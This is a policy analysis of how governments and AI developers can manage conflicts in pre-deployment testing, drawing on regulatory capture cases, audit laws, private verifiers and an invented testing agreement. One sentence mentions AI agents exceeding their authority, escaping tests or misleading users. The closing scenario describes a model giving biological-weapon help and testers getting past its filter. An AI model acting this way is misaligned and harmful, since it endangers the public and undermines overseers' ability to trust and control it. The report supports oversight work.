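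Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said that ties like the consultants' do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Insiders said that the consultants mainly organised meetings and collected questions, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Comparing the summaries with the original comments could reveal bias, but no such comparison seems to be public.

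#### A possible gap between the law and the Code

In February 2026, after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into whether the Code requires less than the AI Act. The Act requires developers to keep information on the energy they use to develop a model, while the Code allegedly allows exemptions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. If the complaint is right, there is a gap between the law and its application, but that would not show who caused the gap, which could also be a drafting mistake.

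### Bigger counts of industry influence

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) identified 249 instances of AI companies influencing regulation. The most common kinds were shaping public debate, and violating laws or interpreting them contentiously. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most frequent justifications.

This collection is much larger than 17 interviews could provide, but its categories are broad. Regulation sometimes stifles innovation, so a company that says so may be trying to mislead officials or may be right. Zeerak Talat, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of Big Tobacco and Big Pharma* that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

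Lobbying budgets are similarly weak evidence of influence. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Companies that spend that much presumably expect something in return, but they might spend most when they are losing.

In January 2026, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory compared the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital laws, with what large technology companies had asked for. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* presents the overlap as a sign of the companies' influence. Some of it probably is, but the Commission had already made deregulation a priority. A stronger test would be whether the package includes requests that only the large companies made and that did not fit the Commission's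 existing plans.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly in the United States, lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. Boeing pays these "authorized representatives", but in this role they represent the FAA.

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new software that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and most pilots did not know MCAS existed.

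*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed design flaws, Boeing's secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", and attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture. The committee had investigated for 18 months, received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews.

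Much of the evidence shows that the FAA lacked information:

- In 2013 an authorized representative agreed with Boeing's plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function. This would avoid stricter certification requirements and more pilot training.
- In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. The representative did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough.
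- A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share this result, and it did not.

The FAA had handed part of its job to representatives whose careers depended on Boeing, and some of them protected the company's interests while acting for the FAA. This differs from a regulator not knowing about a danger, because that regulator may still care about safety as much as ever.

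The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had the relevant information. FAA specialists had judged some of Boeing's designs potentially unsafe and in breach of the rules, and managers overruled them at Boeing's request. Managers may sometimes be right to overrule a specialist, but a pattern of doing so for one company is much stronger evidence of capture than the missing information is.

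A February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff supports the committee's view. Of those who responded, 49% believed the agency would not address safety concerns, 43% thought it delegated too much certification work to industry, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report problems. However, the survey followed the crashes, and some staff may have been less critical before them.

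Other official inquiries judged delegation less harshly. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that delegation on this scale need not compromise safety if the FAA stays sufficiently involved. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system as a whole was effective.

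The FAA said that its well-established processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Flying had become much safer over the previous decades, but that record is better evidence about delegation in general than about a case in which Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots.

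Government testing of AI differs from this arrangement because UK AISI and CAISI run tests with their own staff. The White House Accord is closer, since each company employs or chooses the people who check its work. Those people don't report to a regulator like the FAA.

### Drug reviews with a deadline

In 1992 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies for reviewing their products. The fees let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it agreed to performance goals, including deadlines. Critics objected that the FDA would depend too heavily on the companies' money. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months and kept the 6-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

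The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, as KFF Health News reported in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). The agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within the deadlines, although no law required it to meet them.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, examined the deadlines' effect on safety with the medical student Evan James Zucker and the professor of medicine Jerry Avorn. They published their results in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. Using data on new drugs since 1950, they found that the deadlines had caused approvals to bunch in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

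| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were five and a half times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline. The intervals are very wide because few drugs had such problems, so the true effect could be fairly small or very large.

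Rushed reviewers might have missed problems. Or these drugs may have taken nearly all the available time because they were harder to judge, and they might have caused more problems under any schedule. Difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation, because the comparison group included drugs that took even longer and missed the deadline. But reviewers might let the most worrying applications run late and approve the merely difficult ones on time.

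FDA staff replied in the journal that the study contained data errors and that the agency's figures did not support its conclusions. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data and defended their main finding. In 2012 Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall used more detailed data and again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that these approvals led to more safety problems. Together the papers are fairly good evidence that deadlines made some decisions worse, but much weaker evidence of how much worse.

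Neither paper shows that reviewers came to share the companies' goals. A reviewer can want safe drugs as much as ever and still overlook something when time is short. The agency's goals may have changed more than the reviewers' did, because Congress and the companies had come to judge it partly on speed. Faster reviews also helped patients waiting for a useful drug, so some change in goals may have been right.

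Officials who test AI models under President Trump's June 2026 order also have a time limit, of 30 days. If the testing agencies start measuring their success by how many tests they finish in time, they could face the same problem. One check would be to compare the faults that users later find in models whose tests ended on the last day with those they find in other models. Outsiders can't make this comparison while the government keeps the results secret.

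### Cooperation that made flying and nuclear power safer

Close cooperation does not always weaken oversight. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, incident statistics and expert assessments. They think industry groups were key to improving safety in both industries and that similar groups could play an important part in AI.

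One of the best-known aviation schemes is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry set up in the late 1990s. Its members study accidents and minor incidents, agree on which measures would prevent the most deaths, and adopt them voluntarily. The FAA says the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, though better aircraft and new regulations also contributed to this.

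The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants inspect each plant, rate it, and report privately to its management. Insurers consider the ratings. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but the government had also tightened its own rules after the accident.

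Private criticism did not always work. The institute had repeatedly warned the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sharply criticised the company's leadership, and the top executives left in 1988. The institute had found the problem first, but the company did not act until a regulator used its power to close the plant.

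The agency involved in this success in aviation also oversaw the 737 MAX. An airline that reports a near miss to a shared scheme helps everyone avoid the next one, and does not need the scheme's permission to keep flying. Boeing's representatives, by contrast, were helping to decide whether their employer could sell its new aircraft. Cooperation seems safer when the partners are learning from past mistakes than when one is waiting for the other's approval.

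Pre-deployment testing of AI has features of both. UK AISI cannot refuse approval, so a developer has less to lose by being open with it than Boeing had with the FAA. But the test still comes just before a launch, when the developer most wants a good result.

### What AI developers have in common, and what they lack

| Condition | Airlines and nuclear plants | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
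| One firm's accident hurts the others | Yes, especially in nuclear power | Yes for a catastrophe, less clearly for smaller failures |
| A strong regulator stands behind the scheme | Yes | In the EU, but not in Britain or the United States |
| Firms collect comparable incident data | Yes | Apparently not |

After Three Mile Island, every American nuclear company had to fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. Rival AI developers quickly signed the White House Accord after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that they share this risk to some extent.

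But nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little to gain from another plant's trouble, whereas a business that stops trusting one company's chatbot can buy a competitor's. In Gan's model, developers race even though one company's catastrophe would ruin them all. Shared risk is therefore less likely to produce cooperation among AI developers than it was among nuclear companies.

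The EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and Britain and the United States have no regulator with similar powers. The US government can still act harshly, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. But developers had no clear rules for avoiding those controls, whereas a nuclear company knew what its regulator expected and could improve its plant before an inspection.

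The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) credits shared data with helping aviation predict accidents instead of only reacting to them. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft and record the same measurements, so an analyst can compare airlines and see when one has unusually many unstable landings.

AI developers have begun to share some information. *Our purpose* describes plans by the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to create a charter and a board and look for ways to work with governments. In 2025, the Forum's members agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such information may help a company fix a particular flaw, but it does not show whose models misbehave most often.

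There seems to be no common public record of how often each developer's agents exceed their authority, escape a test or mislead a user. Developers run enough agents to collect this data without waiting for a disaster. They would first have to count the same events in the same way. Each would then risk looking worse than a competitor that searched less carefully for these events.

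## Methods for managing the conflict and the evidence for them

Comparable data on how often AI agents misbehave would reduce factual disputes between a developer and its public partner. They could still disagree over how long to test, what to publish and who decides on a release. Partners can manage these disputes by writing better terms, and lawmakers can back the voluntary work with legal duties. Governments can also assign the checking to private verifiers, separate testers from the officials who promote or buy AI, or merge the partners into one project.

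### Better terms between the partners

In *Risks in Public–Private Partnerships*, Rybnicek and colleagues collected remedies as well as risks from the papers they reviewed. Several of these remedies would fit into an AI testing agreement, though each could fail there.

| Remedy | Trouble it addresses | How it could fail in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Each partner states its own goals | Unclear or hidden goals | A partner lists its respectable goals and leaves out the rest |
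| Milestones and fixed deadlines | Delay | Testers rush their work as the deadline approaches |
| Regular renegotiation | Gaps in the contract | The partner that needs the deal more gives way every time |
| A procedure for conflicts | Quarrels that spread | The procedure takes weeks and the launch is days away |
| A right to leave | Goals that have become incompatible | The developer threatens to leave whenever it dislikes a result |

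Stating goals openly helps most when the goals are different but compatible, because the regulator and developer can then design one test that serves both. If the goals are incompatible, stating them won't resolve the conflict, but it can save both sides months of pointless negotiation.

One reviewed paper recommends changing the contract every year, because planning too far ahead takes a lot of time. Even a year is a long time in AI, since OpenAI launched at least three models in September 2026 alone. Making the contract very detailed doesn't solve the problem either, because the partners can get lost in it.

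Rybnicek and colleagues did not compare partnerships that used one of these remedies with similar ones that did not, so we can't tell how much difference any of the remedies makes.

#### Trust, sanctions and shared risk

Warsen, Klijn and Koppenjan (2019), in *Mix and Match*, came closer to testing what works. They studied 25 partnerships in the Netherlands and Flanders that built and maintained infrastructure such as roads, prisons and swimming pools. They interviewed 74 people who had worked on the projects, 72 of whom also filled in a survey.

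A project counted as outstanding if both partners thought it was on time, on budget and good value for money. Partners' satisfaction could then move its score up or down. Twelve of the 25 projects qualified. Warsen and colleagues looked for combinations of four conditions that the successful projects had in common:

- **Trust**, meaning that each partner expects the other not to take advantage of it.
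- **Shared risk**, meaning that the contract divides the major risks instead of giving them all to the company.
- **Conflict management**, such as raising sensitive issues early and having informal ways to settle them.
- **Strict sanctions**, meaning that the government consistently imposes the penalties in the contract.

The study found three successful combinations of conditions, which overlap because some projects had more than one combination. The table also includes two groups of projects that had only one condition.

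| Conditions present | Projects | Outstanding projects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and shared risk | 9 | 7 |
| Shared risk, conflict management and strict sanctions | 4 | 3 |
| Trust and conflict management, without strict sanctions | 4 | 4 |
| Trust only | 5 | 3 |
| Strict sanctions only | 5 | 0 |

Several successful projects had both penalties and trust, although Warsen and colleagues had expected penalties to damage trust. They suggest that consistent penalties make a government predictable, or that a company that trusts the government finds its penalties easier to accept.

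Trust was strongly associated with success in these data. Of the 17 projects with high trust, 11 were outstanding, compared with one of the eight others. But partners also trust each other more when a project is going well, and Warsen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out this explanation. The same people rated both trust and success, and some combinations occurred in only one project.

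A survey of 144 people in Dutch partnerships, described in *Putting the pieces together*, also linked trust to better performance, but it does not show which causes which.

A testing institute without legal powers cannot impose penalties, so the combination of trust and conflict management is the easiest for it to copy. The comparison is imperfect because the governments in those four projects could have imposed penalties and chose to be lenient, while a developer would be dealing with an institute that has no penalties to impose.

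Trust also has to last when staff change. *Relational quality in public–private partnerships* (Warsen, 2023), a review of 99 articles, notes that individuals rarely stay for the whole of a long partnership, so organisations need to turn personal trust into shared routines. This is a particular problem for an office like CAISI, which lost two directors within months.

### Legal duties behind voluntary work

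Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a way to combine cooperation with force in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. In their **enforcement pyramid**, a regulator begins at the base with persuasion. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then to fines, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates.

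Most companies should never get far up the enforcement pyramid, because they know the penalties get harsher at each step. The middle steps matter as much as the top one, because a regulator whose only penalty is to close a company will hesitate to use it over a late report, and the company knows this.

The pyramid addresses the conflict over speed and cost by increasing the penalties for refusing to comply. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant case fits the theory, since the owner ignored private criticism until the regulator shut the plant down. But a regulator can only respond to violations it discovers. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two scholars of regulation, pointed out in 2008 that escalating one step at a time may also be unsuitable for catastrophic risks. A warning letter would be a poor first response to a developer about to release a model that can design a biological weapon.

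The US federal government has mild and severe enforcement options but few in between. In June 2026, its experts could ask Anthropic for changes, or the Commerce Department could impose export controls that took the company's best models offline for everyone. A fine or a short, clearly defined delay would have done less damage and been a more credible threat.

#### What signing the EU code gives a company

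The EU has most of the steps, since the AI Office can move from technical talks to fines and finally to having a model restricted or withdrawn.

Signing the EU's code of practice gives a developer an accepted way to show that it meets the AI Act's duties until official European standards are ready, but it doesn't give the developer immunity. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine, which might reduce it.

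Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only one chapter. Both companies must still meet their duties under the AI Act, but they can't use the parts they did not sign as a convenient way to prove compliance.

By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to tell how it would treat a company that attends every meeting but changes nothing.

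#### California's law and the federal challenge to state rules

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a similar system in which companies write their own rules, a regulator approves them, and the state enforces them. SB 53 doesn't require that approval, so a developer can write an undemanding framework and still comply fully.

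The Trump administration opposes such state laws. In a January 2026 Department of Justice memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, the attorney general set up a group of lawyers to challenge them. The executive order behind this effort does not itself cancel any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* (2026) explains. To do that, the government has to persuade a court or get Congress to act.

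Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* named SB 53 as a possible target for a federal challenge, on the theory that it violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. The federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law seems to have been against Colorado's instead, when it joined a lawsuit xAI had filed in April, according to Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026). SB 53 was apparently still in force in July, when DLA Piper (2026) compared it with similar laws in New York and Illinois.

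#### A yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois went further than California with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of AI developers. Dougherty (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 and that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Illinois's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

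The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, written before the bill became law, specifies how the audit works.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer |
| What protects the auditor's independence? | Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
| What may the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
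| How can the developer protect its secrets? | It can require on-site review and restrict copying and note-taking |
| What does the public get? | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| What may the developer remove? | Only material such as trade secrets and security risks, and it must normally explain why |

These rules resolve several of the disputes over access and publication that developers and evaluators now settle by private contract. They also fill one of the largest gaps in the White House Accord, which doesn't require signatories to publish their audits.

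The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has adequate documentation and follows its own framework, in which the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore pass the audit even though its model is dangerous.

The rule on fees also has a gap. It bars a developer from paying more for a good result, but the developer can still switch auditors the next year. An auditor that wants to keep a valuable client therefore has a reason to be lenient.

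The fines are small for the largest companies. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million under the EU's 3% limit, a hundred times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

The bill also requires large developers to send the state summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal a dangerous research prototype that a pre-launch test would miss because its developer never plans to release it. However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the bill would not settle a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

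Concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. These concerns are reasonable for a company that has to let an auditor in, but a company could also use rules on these subjects to weaken an audit. The amendments alone therefore do not show whether Anthropic was helping the lawmakers or protecting itself.

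### Private verifiers between the partners

Public-choice economists study officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with interests of their own. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball uses their ideas to argue against a single government regulator. A single regulator has a monopoly, so nobody can go elsewhere if it is slow, badly run or too close to an interest group. Ball also expects governments to adopt new technology late and to underfund the work. His example is the office that enforces American export controls on AI chips. The office has relied on outdated computer systems despite support from both parties.

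His alternative is a market for regulation:

1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses several private verifiers.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of them.
3. The verifier publishes safety standards and audits the developer once a year.
4. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
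5. If the commission finds that a verifier was negligent, it can cancel the verifier's licence. Every developer certified by that verifier then loses its protection.

The scheme gives developers a reason to accept outside checks without forcing them to. It also puts a neutral verifier between the developer and the state. This could ease the conflict over secrecy, because a company may share more with the verifier than with an agency that might use the information against it.

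Developers might choose the most lenient verifier, but Ball expects the shared loss of protection to prevent this. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $10 million a year, and the developer values its legal protection at $500 million. The developer will avoid the lenient verifier only if choosing it raises the yearly chance of losing that protection by more than 2 percentage points.

That may not happen if the commission discovers negligence only after a disaster. The commission might also hesitate to cancel the licence of one of the largest verifiers, because doing so could expose half the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

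Ball acknowledges that independence would be a problem. Verifiers need experts, many of whom will come from AI companies and may still own shares in them. He suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff they make up.

#### How much protection to offer

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman support a similar scheme with a larger role for government. The government would decide which outcomes matter, such as preventing biological attacks or protecting children, and licensed independent verification organizations would compete to test for them. Hadfield and Freedman argue that companies have the technical knowledge but no democratic right to decide what risks everyone else should accept.

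The main examples given of private bodies that work well all depend on government. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Private fire codes have force because states adopt them into law. These cases support the view that private verifiers need public backing, but they don't show that competition between verifiers improves safety, because FINRA has no real competitor.

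The legal reward would also be smaller. A bill introduced in Ohio would have courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care, but a victim could still rebut that with evidence. Ball considered a similar weaker version and expected some companies not to take part. A government therefore has to choose between attracting more developers and leaving more victims able to sue.

Both proposals have ties to Fathom, which promotes independent verification. Freedman runs Fathom, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper.

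Paying verifiers for results is also difficult because the desired result is the prevention of a catastrophe that has never happened. A government can't measure success at this the way it can measure a fall in a factory's emissions, so it has to rely on substitutes such as test scores, which may miss the danger.

#### What happens when the auditor's client chooses the auditor

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected a group of factories and assigned auditors to them at random. They paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements.

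Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system reported much more honestly, and their factories then reduced their pollution. Because factories were randomly assigned to the new system, this is much better evidence than a comparison of case studies.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the improvement to random assignment alone. AI audits are also harder to repeat than measurements of chimney emissions. Still, the result is a strong reason to doubt schemes in which developers pick their own verifiers, as in Illinois and Ball's proposal. A public body could assign verifiers and pay them with fees from all large developers. Random assignment would need more qualified verifiers than exist today, since METR took part in all three embedded assessments completed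 by October 2026.

#### Four models compared

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts and then rated four possible systems for AI.

| System | Security achieved | Likelihood that companies comply | Burden on industry |
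|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | High | High | High |
| Approval needed to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they concern security, such as protecting models from theft, more than safety in general. The order is plausible, however, because a company that can leave a scheme limits how strict the scheme can be. One advantage of industry certification, according to Mitch and colleagues, is that companies may take rules more seriously when they helped to write them.

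Making approval a condition of federal contracts would let the government withhold payment, which it cannot do under most testing agreements. This could support safety testing, but it could also repeat the Anthropic dispute, in which the customer used its buying power against a safeguard.

### Keeping testers apart from promoters and buyers

Some of the conflict is within the government. An official whose department promotes American AI, or hopes to buy it, has a reason to prefer good test results. Separating testing from these other jobs means giving it to a body with its own budget, a safety mandate and a head whom other departments cannot easily remove.

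In other industries, governments usually separated safety regulation from conflicting duties after something had gone wrong. After critics complained that the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a new commission. The US Minerals Management Service collected money from offshore drilling and policed its safety until the government split it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident.

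These reforms show that governments have repeatedly considered the mixture dangerous. They are weak evidence that separation makes an industry safer, because governments tightened other rules at the same time and the accidents had also frightened companies.

Removing a regulator's duty to promote an industry does not always stop it from deferring to companies. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, two decades before the agency certified the 737 MAX, but FAA managers still overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

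Separation also has a drawback for a testing institute that cannot demand access. Britain has been able to offer developers safety work and public-sector business together. An institute with no connection to that business would have less to offer, and developers might give it less access. Separation therefore works best when the institute has a legal right to test.

Separating safety testing from industry promotion would make disagreements between departments easier to see, though it would not prevent them. If an independent tester published a warning and the commerce minister allowed the release anyway, the public would know who had made the decision. If one office did both jobs, it might never publish the warning.

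Even some strict proposals would leave safety oversight and economic promotion in the same department. The government-enforced system that Mitch and colleagues describe would put a new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth.

### Merging the partners into one project

A government and its developers could also build advanced AI together instead of negotiating as opposing parties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a project that the United States would lead with its allies and the main AI and chip companies. The model for the project is closer to the F-35 fighter, which the US government developed with a private contractor and several allied countries, than to the international nuclear agreements that the name recalls.

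The project would first buy advanced chips and use them to train one frontier model. If that went well, the partners would build larger computing centres and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers might then sell their best chips only to the project for a time.

Bringing developers into a single project would address the source of the conflict. They would no longer compete with each other to release first, so each would have less to lose from another month of testing. A clear lead over outsiders would give the project time for safety work, and the government would not have to ask a company's permission to see a model.

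Belfield ranks the allied project against separate private projects and a purely national one. He puts it first for safety, legitimacy, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. It comes second to the national project for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are one researcher's judgements and don't show how large the differences are.

The costs would be considerable:

- **Money.** Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest computing centres could require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. He expects companies and allies to share the bill, but the F-35 is notorious for its delays and cost overruns.
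- **Decisions.** If every country has a veto, the project may get stuck. If the United States decides alone, the allies can only complain or leave.
- **Working conditions.** Protection against foreign spies could mean windowless rooms, intrusive background checks and a ban on personal devices. Many AI researchers would dislike this, and the work would slow down.
- **Secrecy.** People who cannot discuss their work openly may miss each other's mistakes. Belfield notes that secrecy contributed to false alarms in the Cold War, such as the American belief in a "missile gap".

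Companies would also keep their own goals. Belfield thinks they would join willingly only if they could profit, partly because their executives hold much of their wealth in shares. The old dispute over profit and safety could therefore continue on the project's board.

A merger also creates a problem for testing, because a government that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to want it released, and no independent public partner would be left to object. The merger would undo the separation of roles unless a court, a legislature or another country could still inspect the project.

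The plan looks harder after the events of 2026 than it did in 2024. The White House asked American developers to keep new models from British testers until its own agencies had finished testing them, even though Britain is one of America's closest allies. The Dutch station projects also give some reason for caution, because partners who began with a joint plan ended up dividing the work between them.

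### An invented testing agreement

Suppose a public institute without legal powers wants to test a developer's models. The two could use several of these methods in one agreement.

| Dispute | Clause |
|---|---|
| Time | Testing begins on versions saved during training. The institute gets 10 days with the finished model, and can extend this by 14 days if it finds a serious danger. During the extension, only vetted customers may use the model. |
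| Secrecy | Testers work in the developer's offices, and the developer logs what they open. They may not join a competitor for a year. |
| Publication | The institute publishes its main findings within 30 days of the release. The developer may remove only trade secrets and security risks, and a reviewer whom both sides chose in advance settles disagreements within five days. |
| A serious finding | The institute tells a named senior employee within a day and a board committee within three days. The developer must answer in writing before a general release. If the danger remains, the institute may inform a named government agency. |
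| Unforeseen problems | The partners renegotiate every six months and after any major incident. |
| Leaving | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Tests already under way continue, and the institute announces the departure. |

The partners would also attach a list of their separate goals. The developer might write that it needs to launch before a competitor, and the institute might write that it must be able to warn ministers about weapons. Neither goal is shameful, and each explains why the partner that holds it will resist certain changes.

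Suppose the developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 15 March. On 8 March the testers find that, despite its safeguards, the model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The senior employee knows by the next day and the board committee by 11 March. The institute extends the testing to 25 March, and the developer opens the model to vetted customers while its engineers work on a filter.

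The clauses have worked well so far. Nobody has disputed whether the finding was serious enough to report, and the developer has kept some revenue. The agreement on publication also prevents the developer from suppressing the result.

On 20 March the testers get past the new filter. The developer accepts this but believes very few people could turn the model's answers into a weapon, and points out that a competitor already sells a model nearly as capable. The institute agrees with both points but still thinks the remaining danger is too great, while the developer thinks it is acceptable.

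On 25 March the extension runs out and the developer may release the model. A longer extension would have postponed the same argument. The partners could also have let an arbitrator decide. An arbitrator can judge whether the testers got their 10 days or whether a sentence reveals a trade secret, but she could not determine from the contract or the test results how small the chance of mass death must be for the benefits of a new model to justify it.

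The developer would probably refuse to sign an agreement that gave her this decision, or leave before the next model if she ruled against it. Only a law could make her ruling binding on a developer that wanted to leave. Unless the law also covered the competitor, the more dangerous model might come from someone else.
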